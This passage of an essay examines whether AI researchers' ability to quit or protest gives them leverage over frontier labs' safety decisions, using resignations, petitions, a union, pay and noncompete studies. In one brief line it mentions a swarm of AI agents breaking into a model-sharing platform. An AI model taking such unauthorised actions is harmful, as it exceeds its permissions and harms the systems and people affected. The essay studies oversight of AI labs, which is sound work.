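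People who still work at a company rarely agree in public with someone who has just denounced it. Hubinger and Marks took some risk by doing so, although less than they would have at most employers, because Anthropic's executives had said for years that AI could be catastrophic.

#### What Anthropic did next

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic immediately, whatever its competitors did, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety rules and report incidents. He also proposed an agreement among companies in democratic countries and then one between governments, both of which depended on others.

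Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He did not cite the resignation as a reason, though the timing could suggest a link.

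Before Coxon left, Anthropic had also recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and the evaluation group METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year. A three-step plan that includes diplomacy with authoritarian governments is also unlikely to have been developed in four days. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how Amodei talked about it afterwards, but seems less likely to have changed what Anthropic promised.

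The staff petition of July 2026 is more likely to have influenced Amodei. In it, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories asked for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. The petition was known as "pacing the frontier", and Amodei used that phrase in the title of his essay and linked to the petition's website. He may have borrowed a popular slogan without being persuaded by it, but he endorsed a slower pace in September, two months after his staff had asked for one.

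Commercial motives are also possible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A company in the lead has less to fear from a general slowdown than one that is behind. Commercial motives don't explain the evaluators very well, though, because Anthropic took on that burden alone.

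Anthropic kept the promise, at least for the first two months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun getting employee-like access. By then Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI signed it too, so Anthropic was no longer the only company committed to outside evaluation, and the government was now also asking for it.

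The first results of this access came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and could say when Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair worry for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but the redactions also mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

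Embedded evaluators notice problems from inside a laboratory and report them, which is part of what people hope conscientious staff will do. Anthropic said that they shouldn't own shares in the company, so they don't have a large financial stake in its next release. However, they can't withhold anything the laboratory needs to build a model, and they depend on an arrangement that Anthropic entered voluntarily.

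None of this gave Coxon what he had asked for, which was that private companies stop deciding by themselves whether to race. Amodei wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. This would count as a partial success if Coxon had only wanted the race to be watched more closely.

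### Leike, Sharma and Hitzig

Three earlier resignations also came with public explanations, and none is known to have changed the decision or situation that its author complained about.

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

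Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril and wrote that it is hard to let one's values govern one's actions. He did not name a decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success.

Zoë Hitzig gave a much more specific reason for leaving OpenAI the same month. The company was starting to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and she argued in the New York Times that advertising would push it to exploit what people had told the chatbot. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

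It isn't surprising that these departures achieved so little inside the companies. Once a researcher has left, her employer can't win her back by giving way, so it has a reason to change course only if others may follow her or if customers and politicians care about what she said. A researcher who still has her job and an open offer elsewhere has more leverage, because her employer can keep her by changing course.

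The three left a record, and later critics of OpenAI often repeat Leike's complaint. But a resignation letter is a slow way to influence a company that plans to release its next model in a few months.

### Military contracts and the union at DeepMind

Google's staff tried to repeat their success over Maven but failed. In 2024 the company fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter against letting the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Google and OpenAI both signed contracts that allowed the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their AI on classified work.

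The same kind of demand had worked at Google in 2018, when more people signed and the contract was small. By refusing in 2026, Google could have lost the Pentagon's goodwill and let its competitors take the work. Google's leaders had also changed their position. In 2025, when the company dropped its ban on AI applications likely to cause harm, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cited "geopolitical uncertainties" and said that AI companies needed to work with governments. Lovely mentions no threat to resign in connection with either 2026 letter.

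Anthropic refused to sign a similar contract without guarantees against mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic's executives made the decision to refuse, so it wasn't a victory for staff over management. But Curi reported that when the company later tried to settle its dispute with the Pentagon, its researchers complicated the negotiations. Staff who can leave may therefore have the most influence when executives want to retreat from a promise that attracted those staff.

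Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise in the first half of 2026, the first at a frontier laboratory to do so. They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They were considering "research strikes" if Google refused, in which staff would keep making minor updates but avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, Google's chatbot.

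This is the exit without resignation that Clark and colleagues described. The strikers hoped to avoid detection, which would make it hard for Google to fire them. But the strike couldn't persuade anyone if nobody noticed it, so the union would have to announce it while keeping its members' names secret. Managers could then deny that the strike was having any effect, and they might believe this themselves because AI research is so unpredictable.

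An earlier episode at DeepMind suggests that an employer can also respond to an objection by raising pay. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they secured a promise of an independent ethics board, which met once. In 2017 they tried to break away from Google. Google raised pay for them and their staff, and they stayed. In the exit-voice game, an employer could only give way or ignore an objection. A rich employer can also pay the objector enough to push E below 0, and then proceed as planned.

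Suppose a researcher would gain 0.3 by leaving over a dropped safety test. If the company gave her extra shares worth 0.4 to her, which she would lose by leaving, she would instead be 0.1 worse off if she left, and her threat to quit would end. If the shares cost the company less than the test would, it has no reason to bring back the test. This works only on researchers who would stay for money, but the company doesn't need to keep all of them.

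### Who is left when the worried leave

A laboratory may become more reckless each time a researcher resigns over safety. Suppose 20 of its 100 researchers would object to an unsafe release, and ten of them quit. If the company replaces them from a pool where only one person in ten would object, it ends up with 11 objectors. Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railway raises the same worry, and Granovetter's threshold model suggests the effect could be worse. Suppose that in a group of ten, one person would speak up alone and each of the others would speak only after someone else had. If that one person leaves without explanation, the other nine stay silent.

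In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's departure contract, estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left within several months. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about the risks was "crucial". Two months later, Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for AGI, also resigned, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

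OpenAI's employees were still willing to dissent after the departures of 2024. Two years later, some were funding political opponents of the company's president. More than 100 had signed the letter about the Pentagon, and in September 2026 two of its safety staff said publicly that the laboratories should slow down. The departures may have done damage in another way, because the people who left worked on safety evaluations. Hundreds of other engineers can object to a donation, but they would not notice that a test result looks wrong.

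Resignations can also embolden the people who stay, if the person leaving says why. Suppose the person with threshold 0 in the group of ten quits and publishes her reasons. Her colleagues now know that one person has acted, which leads the other nine to act, just as if she had stayed and objected.

Something like this happened after Coxon's posts. Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, meaning that people reveal what they privately believe once they see others do it. Hubinger and Marks had presumably long held their views, and Coxon gave them an occasion to state them. But neither is known to have threatened to leave, and an executive can tolerate an employee who thinks the company may destroy the world as long as that employee keeps working.

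If Marks is right that the most senior people at Anthropic are the most concerned, then its departures haven't filtered out concern, as originally feared. They may instead filter out the belief that one shouldn't take part. Coxon and Hubinger apparently agree about the danger but disagree about whether a responsible person should stay. A laboratory could lose everyone who thinks like Coxon and still have a staff that is frightened of what it's building but keeps building it because it thinks a competitor would be worse.

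Resignations do seem to leave a laboratory with a less cautious staff, but the effect seems smaller than critics of quitting suppose, and it depends a lot on publicity. Any resignation removes a critic, but colleagues learn nothing from a silent one, while a public one may make several of them braver for a while. Where the worried people go also matters. Leike continued to work on AI safety at Anthropic, where he could make that company more careful and more attractive to the next person who wanted to leave OpenAI. Coxon left the industry, so no laboratory benefited from his caution.

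### Why famous cases mislead

The table lists the main cases side by side, including the 2023 letter. It leaves out the union because the union's campaign had barely started at the time of the vote.

| Case | What staff wanted | Threat or departure | What the employer did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End of a Pentagon contract | About a dozen left | Let it lapse | Bad press, small contract |
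| DeepMind's founders, 2017 | Independence from Google | Tried to break away | Raised pay | Little else |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Altman's return | Over 700 threatened to leave | Reinstated him | Pressure from Microsoft and investors |
| Leike, 2024 | More priority for safety | Left | Dissolved his team | His departure and Sutskever's left it without leaders |
| Hitzig, 2026 | No advertising in ChatGPT | Left | Went ahead | Need for revenue |
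| Pentagon letters, 2026 | Limits on military use | None reported | Google and OpenAI signed contracts | Government pressure, competition |
| Brockman's donations, 2026 | End of his political funding | Warning that others would leave | He withheld $25 million | Public criticism, his own concerns |
| "Pacing the frontier", 2026 | Tools to slow AI development | None reported | Laboratories paused some work; Amodei endorsed pacing | Hacking by AI agents |
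| Coxon, 2026 | A slower race, perhaps a temporary ban | Left | Anthropic admitted outside evaluators | The petition, the same hacking, the share sale |

These nine cases can't support much of a conclusion, because they are few and were not chosen at random. Staff got a clear reversal in three, and in all three somebody had left, or had threatened or warned that people would. But leaving didn't help Leike or Hitzig, and the petitioners got part of what they wanted without any known threat.

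The cases in this section come from press reports, and journalists are more likely to cover staff successes than failures. Suppose staff object to 200 decisions over several years and get 20 of them reversed. Reporters cover 12 of the 20 successes, because an executive backing down makes a good story, but only 18 of the 180 failures. Anyone who collects the press reports will find 12 successes in 30 cases and conclude that staff win 40% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

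The public record could also understate staff influence. If an executive drops a plan after a few unhappy messages, both sides have reasons to keep quiet about it. The public knows about the June dispute at OpenAI in such detail only because the Slack messages reached a reporter. Dozens of similar disputes may have gone unreported, and staff may have won many of them. Dramatic resignations, however, attract attention even when they fail.

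Academic surveys are of limited help. Belfield (2020), *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and found some notable successes, which he attributed to a shared culture and the bargaining power of scarce skills. That explanation fits Maven well. But his review appeared before Google fired its protesters in 2024 and before the Pentagon letters failed, so it covers the years when staff were doing best. Any list of public campaigns also leaves out the disputes that never became public.

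Another problem with counting campaigns is that employees are more likely to threaten to leave when they think the employer will give way. A high success rate could therefore mean that threats work, or only that employees make them when they have nearly won. Some employees signed the 2023 letter, for example, after Altman's return had become likely.

A better study would start with a laboratory's decisions. For every model release and government contract over a year or two, it would record whether staff objected, whether anyone threatened to leave, what the company would have lost by giving way, and what the company did. Only someone with access to internal messages could do this. METR's team at Anthropic might have enough access to try, though Anthropic could redact the findings.

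## What surveys, pay and staff turnover show about researchers' leverage

A laboratory has reason to worry about a researcher's threat to quit if she has somewhere better to go and the laboratory would lose a lot without her. Pay offers and job moves give a rough idea of how good researchers' alternatives are. It is harder to see how much a laboratory depends on them, because no laboratory wants its staff or rivals to know.

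### Offers and moves between laboratories

Andrew Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up. He left for Meta late in 2025 after Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited him with a package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion. Less than a year later he decided to leave Meta too, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. Some observers speculated that he would start a company, and others that he would join Anthropic.

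Tulloch may have collected little of the $1.5 billion, which was a reported maximum, because packages like his consist largely of shares that vest over several years. But Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that Google and Meta have offered researchers faster vesting, which sometimes lets them turn shares into cash within months. Tulloch reportedly delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new models and its Muse assistant, whereas someone who wanted to put pressure on Meta would have threatened to leave before the launch.

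The table lists the main moves that Axios, Ynetnews, and Kahn and Goldman described.

| Researcher | Left | Went to | When | Reported attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence | Meta | 2025 | Meta's superintelligence project |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines | Meta | Late 2025 | Very high pay |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | January 2026 | Pay, perhaps product work |
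| Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | July 2026 | Unclear |
| John Jumper | Google | Anthropic | July 2026 | Unclear |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Summer 2026 | A more focused job |
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta | Unknown | 2026 | Unclear |

These researchers clearly had excellent alternatives. Google can afford to match almost any offer and designs its own AI chips, yet it lost Shazeer and Jumper within a short time. Google carried on, and as a large investor in Anthropic it still has a small stake in whatever Jumper produces there. A researcher can be extremely valuable to a rival and still be unable to make the old employer change course.

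The table is a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher could get. Tulloch's reported package was about a thousand times OpenAI's average stock-based compensation per worker, although the two figures may cover different periods. A list of famous departures also doesn't give a turnover rate. If five well-known researchers leave a laboratory of 1,000 researchers in a year and the rest stay, reporters may describe an exodus even though turnover was only 0.5%.

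Even an accurate turnover rate would be hard to interpret. A laboratory might lose very few people because they are content, because they would forfeit unvested shares by leaving, or because executives drop any plan that would make them leave. The threat to quit would be working well in the third case, but unvested shares would weaken it. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what the people who stayed had been offered elsewhere and whether they had objected to anything.

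### The defections from Thinking Machines

On January 14, 2026, Fidji Simo announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz from Thinking Machines. All three had worked at OpenAI before. Zoph and Metz had co-founded the start-up, and Schoenholz had been on its founding team. Reports emerged a day later that at least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, and that Guy was also going to OpenAI.

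Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Each woman had an interest in her own account, and both could be partly true.

If Simo's account is right, Zoph lost his job within two days of mentioning that he might leave. This hardly mattered to him, because OpenAI had been working on hiring him for several weeks. A researcher who was bluffing would have been left without a job. Unlike the employer in the exit-voice game, a real employer can dismiss a researcher who objects, so threatening to leave is much safer with a firm offer in hand.

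The departures came when the company was reportedly discussing a funding round at a $50 billion valuation. It had raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Investors dislike it when a founding team breaks up. If the departures lowered the chance of reaching the higher valuation by five percentage points, they cost existing shareholders about $1.9 billion in expectation, ignoring the new money the round would bring in. Few groups of five employees at Google could reduce its value by that much by leaving.

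A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising. That is one anonymous opinion, but the departures would have hurt the start-up whatever Simo intended. Other explanations were that Thinking Machines couldn't get enough chips for its research and that its unclear product plans frustrated staff. It had released only one product, a tool for customising existing models. The former researcher said the frustrations had since been resolved, so they may not have mattered much.

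None of the five is known to have asked Thinking Machines to change how it developed AI. Their departures hurt the company badly but did not restrain it. A departure does more damage to a small, young laboratory than to a large one, regardless of how careful either is. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded to put safety first, lost Gross, its chief executive, to Meta. If researchers leave start-ups like these for the largest laboratories, which matter most for safety, those laboratories gain staff and their employees have fewer other employers to threaten to join.

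Weng became the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year. She said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. The Information reported that within days OpenAI had hired her back for its work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to its business, so its filings might show how much it depends on its staff. Nolan reported that Anthropic's list of risks included the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave out an unlikely one.

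If Anthropic depends heavily on Amodei, its staff have more leverage when they are on his side than when they oppose him. A threat to follow him out would frighten the board for the same reason the 2023 letter frightened OpenAI's. Staff who threatened to leave over one of his decisions would have to succeed without his support, and probably without the support of colleagues who joined because of him.

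The filing's business plan may reveal more about researchers' leverage than its list of risks does. Mowshowitz reads the core of the plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. The company needs its researchers now to carry out the plan, but would need them less if it succeeded.

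### How shares hold people in place

When a stock market listing raises the share price, a researcher's vested shares may make her rich enough to quit, but any unvested shares increase what she would lose by quitting. A researcher promised $4 million in shares over four years owns half of them after two years. If a listing triples the price, that half rises from $2 million to $6 million, and she keeps it even if she resigns. The other half is also worth $6 million, but she gets it only if she stays.

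Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public offering, so its staff had months to consider what an offering would mean for them. An employee whose next shares vested in August had an obvious reason to avoid a dispute with her manager until September.

Axios reported that the prospect of a public listing also attracted some researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI, because they wanted shares before either company went public. This gave researchers at Google and Meta, whose shares already traded, a better alternative to staying, and gave those at Anthropic and OpenAI more reason to stay. A prospective listing could therefore make threats to quit more credible at Google and Meta and less credible at Anthropic and OpenAI.

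A rival laboratory that badly wants a researcher can replace the shares she gives up, but a university, government agency or small nonprofit usually can't. Unvested shares therefore do little to stop researchers from moving between OpenAI and Anthropic, but they make it very expensive to leave the industry. Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic. Leaving would be most expensive for researchers who think no frontier laboratory is behaving responsibly, because they wouldn't want to join the only employers that would compensate them.

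### Leverage over pay and leverage over conduct

High pay shows that laboratories want to keep their researchers, but not that researchers can influence anything besides their pay. Researchers have leverage over a laboratory's conduct only if the laboratory can't satisfy them more easily by paying them more.

In 2014, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Facebook's offer would have paid the founders twice as much, according to Lovely, but Zuckerberg refused to guarantee an independent ethics board in the contract. Google agreed to the board and promised that no military would ever use DeepMind's technology, and the founders sold to Google. Accepting less money in return for those promises is much better evidence of what they wanted than a public statement would have been.

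Three years later, they tried to break away from Google but stayed after it raised their pay. They may still have cared but concluded that they couldn't win. They had been in a stronger position in 2014, when they still owned the company and had another buyer waiting. Google also later dropped its ban on harmful uses, so the protection they had paid for did not last.

The largest laboratories can afford to pay researchers to stay. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Anthropic could give each of its 100 most important researchers an extra $100 million for a total of $10 billion, which is less than 8% of that cash and less than two months of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Paying them might easily cost less than delaying an important model by half a year.

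Executives have to worry most about researchers who would refuse the money, but they can't easily identify them in advance. A researcher could show that she is one of them by accepting a lower offer from a laboratory with better safety practices, or by turning down a retention bonus while repeating her objection. Neither act has much to do with how high salaries are. Rising pay may even make such researchers rarer, because each raise increases what an objector has to give up.

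### How many people stay silent

Researchers can have excellent alternatives and be very hard to replace, yet never raise an objection. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54% it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% a fear of losing equity or vesting.

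The headline was misleading because it mentioned only safety. The question covered staying quiet in an internal meeting about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. An engineer would count towards the 82% whether she had hidden a dangerous test result or once let an exaggerated sales slide pass. She would also count if she said nothing in the meeting but wrote to her manager that evening. The true figure for safety concerns could be anywhere from a few percent to 82%.

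A firm called Movchan Agency ran the survey and published it on its own blog. It is unclear how many people answered, how Movchan found them and who paid for the work. "AI workers" could describe staff at thousands of companies, so the figure can't be taken as the share at OpenAI or Anthropic. People who have stayed silent at work may also be especially keen to answer an anonymous survey about it. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause on AI capabilities, and many said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. Respondents didn't have to act on these answers, and the survey is too weak to be good evidence for either result.

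Being blacklisted would be worse for a researcher than losing equity, because her threat to join a rival is believable only if the rival would hire her. If laboratories privately avoided hiring people known for objecting, speaking up could remove that option. Someone like Shazeer probably has little to fear from this, since competitors would be eager to hire him anyway. A junior researcher with good but replaceable skills can't be so sure.

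The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has designed a much better survey. It limited the survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees have, what stops them from raising those concerns and what happens when they do. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. To check that respondents work at a frontier laboratory, AIWI recruits them through known channels and asks small questions that only an insider could answer.

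AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published the results yet. They will also have limits, because all of the questions are optional, including the name of the employer, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing group. Still, a rough figure for six named companies would be more useful than a precise one for "AI workers" in general.

For now, the best evidence from inside these companies is qualitative. In interviews for AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, published in 2025, many current and former insiders didn't know about, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" after using official channels. AIWI had a reason to choose striking quotes, because it was campaigning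 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which five of the six had not done. But the fears are plausible, and they match what the former OpenAI employee wrote about informal punishment under the LessWrong post.

Similar reports go back several years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report for the US government whose co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". A DeepMind researcher told Lovely in late 2023 that colleagues "don't talk about long-term risk" in the office. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they can say.

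Yet staff at the same companies have joined public campaigns, as International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) noted. Signing a petition with 1,300 others may be easier than being the only person in a meeting who asks whether a test was adequate. Anonymity also seems to help. AIWI has collected six cases of named insiders who raised concerns and 16 anonymous ones, and found that anonymous reports through journalists were far outpacing public ones. But a manager who reads an anonymous complaint in the newspaper can't tell how much the company would lose if that person left.

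### If AI does the research

Lovely argues that AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete. Laboratories can't now train better models without them. Once AI systems can do the research, a company can buy more chips instead of keeping its most expensive staff, and researchers will lose their influence before anyone else.

Even partial automation would weaken researchers' leverage. A company that loses a researcher today has to find someone with similar skills and wait while the newcomer learns how the team works. If an AI system can read the team's code and records and take over most of the researcher's tasks, the company loses much less. In November 2023, the departure of almost everyone at OpenAI would have stopped its research. A mass walkout would do less damage if AI systems could keep running experiments while the staff were away.

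Anthropic has told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code. This fits this account, but the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much a company depends on people. If AI writes 95% of the code, the company may depend more than ever on the few engineers who have to find the serious mistakes in it.

Automation could give each remaining researcher more leverage. A laboratory with 100 equally productive researchers loses 1% of its output when one leaves. If it then automates most of the work, keeps 20 people to direct and check the AI systems, and produces five times as much, each departure would remove 5% of the larger output, provided nobody can cover for the missing person. That is 25 times as much research as the laboratory lost per departure before. Twenty people can also agree on a demand more easily than 100 can.

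The 80 people no longer needed would lose their leverage, however, and they may include most of those who would have objected. Executives would choose the remaining 20, presumably from people they trust, and could pay each of them a great deal. The 20 would keep their power only until AI systems could also direct and check the work. A researcher who refuses to help automate research because she thinks it dangerous leaves these positions to people who don't mind. Weng's new job at OpenAI may be one of the positions that become more powerful for a while.

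Nobody can say with much confidence how long that period will last. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that a survey the company had cited about its use of models was little evidence of the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In the spring of 2026, Lovely expected full automation to arrive later than the end of that year, when some people in the industry thought it might come.

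Lovely concluded that researchers should think carefully about how to use their leverage while they have it. The same expectation could make them more cautious. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of shares often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. A researcher who thinks she has three well-paid years left may want to spend them saving money rather than risk them in a fight with her employer.

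## Studies of job mobility and speaking up in other industries

AI laboratories provide only a handful of cases, and most of them have several possible explanations. Economists have better evidence from other industries. In some studies, a law made it easier or harder for one group of workers to leave but did not affect similar workers elsewhere. In others, an employer let researchers choose at random which workers got a new way to complain. If the affected workers then behaved differently from the rest, the law or the new way to complain was probably the reason.

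### Laws that made leaving easier or harder

Hawaii banned noncompete clauses for technology workers on July 1, 2015, and left them legal for everyone else. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) used government employment records from 2013 to 2017 to study the ban's effects.

Comparing Hawaii's technology workers before and after the ban would not have isolated its effect, because the state's whole economy might have been changing. Suppose the share of technology workers leaving their jobs each quarter rose by 2 percentage points, while the share in other Hawaiian industries rose by 0.7. The state's economy can't explain the 1.3-point difference, but technology workers might have been moving more everywhere. If the difference between technology and other industries grew by 0.3 points in other states, the ban accounts for the remaining 1 point.

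Before Hawaii banned noncompete agreements for technology workers, about 9.1% of them left their employer in a typical quarter. The ban raised this by about one percentage point, or 11%, so a company with 1,000 such workers would have lost roughly 101 each quarter instead of 91. New hires' pay rose by 4.2%, but average pay rose by only 0.7%, presumably because the ban applied only to new contracts. Both effects were weaker after the first year, when the gain in new hires' pay fell from about 5.5% to 1.7%.

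This is good evidence that noncompetes keep people in their jobs, although it comes from one small state. The records count every departure, including dismissals, but don't give reasons, so they don't separate programmers who resigned in disgust from those who got a better offer.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also followed workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average enforcement had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that didn't enforce noncompetes. This comparison is less convincing than the Hawaiian one, because states that enforce noncompetes may differ in other ways that affect technology workers in particular.

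Michigan changed its law in the opposite direction, apparently by accident. In 1985 its legislature reformed the state's antitrust law and repealed a 1905 ban on noncompetes in the process. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention noncompetes, and a lawyer who practised there at the time recalled that "we backed our way into it". This makes the law's effect easier to study. If legislators had acted because too many inventors were leaving, it would be hard to separate the effect of the law from that trend.

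Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan, or in another state that didn't enforce noncompetes, before Michigan began enforcing them. A patent usually names the inventor's employer, so they counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After the change, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. Balasubramanian and colleagues quote 15.4% from the version published in 2009. Michigan inventors' mobility still rose after the change, but more slowly than it would have otherwise. The method misses anyone who changed jobs and never patented again.

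Specialists lost the most mobility. Marx and colleagues contrasted a C++ programmer with a speech recognition scientist. The programmer can use her skills in another industry without breaking her noncompete, but most of the companies that want the scientist compete with her employer. An inventor who was one standard deviation more specialised than average became a further 12.4% less likely to move.

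An AI researcher is more like the speech scientist. Almost every company that would pay millions of dollars for someone who can train a frontier model competes with her current employer, so an enforceable noncompete could cut off nearly all of her well-paid alternatives. The effect on her would probably be larger than the Michigan average. The most famous researchers might avoid a noncompete by refusing to sign one. Marx and colleagues cite a study of Cleveland around 1900, where star inventors got better terms on who owned their inventions.

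### Leverage without leaving

Counting job moves misses the people who matter most to the argument about AI laboratories, because someone whose threat to quit works stays in her job. Changes in her pay may show whether she had leverage, since an employer that fears losing her has a reason to pay her more.

Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, studied 73 changes in state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014. They scored how easily an employer could enforce a noncompete in each state, from 0 in North Dakota, which bans them, to 1 in Florida. More than 90% of the changes came from court rulings, usually in a dispute between one employer and one worker, so the state of the economy is unlikely to have caused them. Johnson and colleagues also found that political and economic trends did little to predict the changes.

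Moving from a state that is fairly lenient on noncompetes (the 25th percentile) to one that is fairly strict (the 75th) lowered average earnings by about 2% and had no clear effect on the total number of job changes. But in industries where noncompetes are common, moves to another employer in the same industry fell by 3.8%. These are the moves that noncompetes are meant to prevent, and the ones that make an AI researcher's threat to quit believable.

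Johnson and colleagues also looked at what workers gain when employers are short of staff. Suppose two engineers take similar jobs during a recession, one in a state where noncompetes are hard to enforce and the other in a strict state, and a boom follows three years later. The first engineer's pay tends to catch up with the boom, because she can use other offers to get a raise or can take a better job. The second engineer's pay stays tied to conditions in the year she was hired. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to direct evidence that people get more from an employer because they could leave, although some of the gain comes from actually leaving and all of it is financial.

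A worker can lose leverage because of contracts that other people have signed. When one state made noncompetes easier to enforce, earnings also fell just across the border in a neighbouring state whose law hadn't changed. The fall there was about three quarters as large as in the state that changed its law, although the estimate is imprecise. *Mobility Constraint Externalities* reported that where noncompetes are common and enforceable, even workers who haven't signed one receive fewer job offers. One likely reason is that fewer people leave to start companies that would hire. If OpenAI's staff had been unable to leave to found Anthropic, researchers at Google would have had one fewer potential employer, whatever was in their own contracts.

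#### Secret agreements in Silicon Valley

Several Silicon Valley companies illegally agreed not to hire each other's staff, until the US Department of Justice investigated them in 2009. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) used salaries that employees had reported on the website Glassdoor to compare these companies with other technology companies before and after the investigation. It found that the agreements had lowered salaries by 5.6%.

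In IZA World of Labor's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley*, Gibson called an earlier estimate of about 5% surprisingly large, because 88% of the affected workers had degrees and the market for such workers is usually competitive. Being well paid and in demand evidently didn't protect them. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, each of them lost around $28,000 over five years, and their stock bonuses and job satisfaction also fell. The companies paid $435 million in damages, about a seventh of what their workers had lost.

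Of the groups in these studies, these workers most resemble AI researchers. Their case also shows how a secret agreement can affect bluffing. An employee who got no call from a competitor might have concluded that nobody else wanted to hire her. Her employer knew about the agreement, so it could safely ignore a threat to join that competitor.

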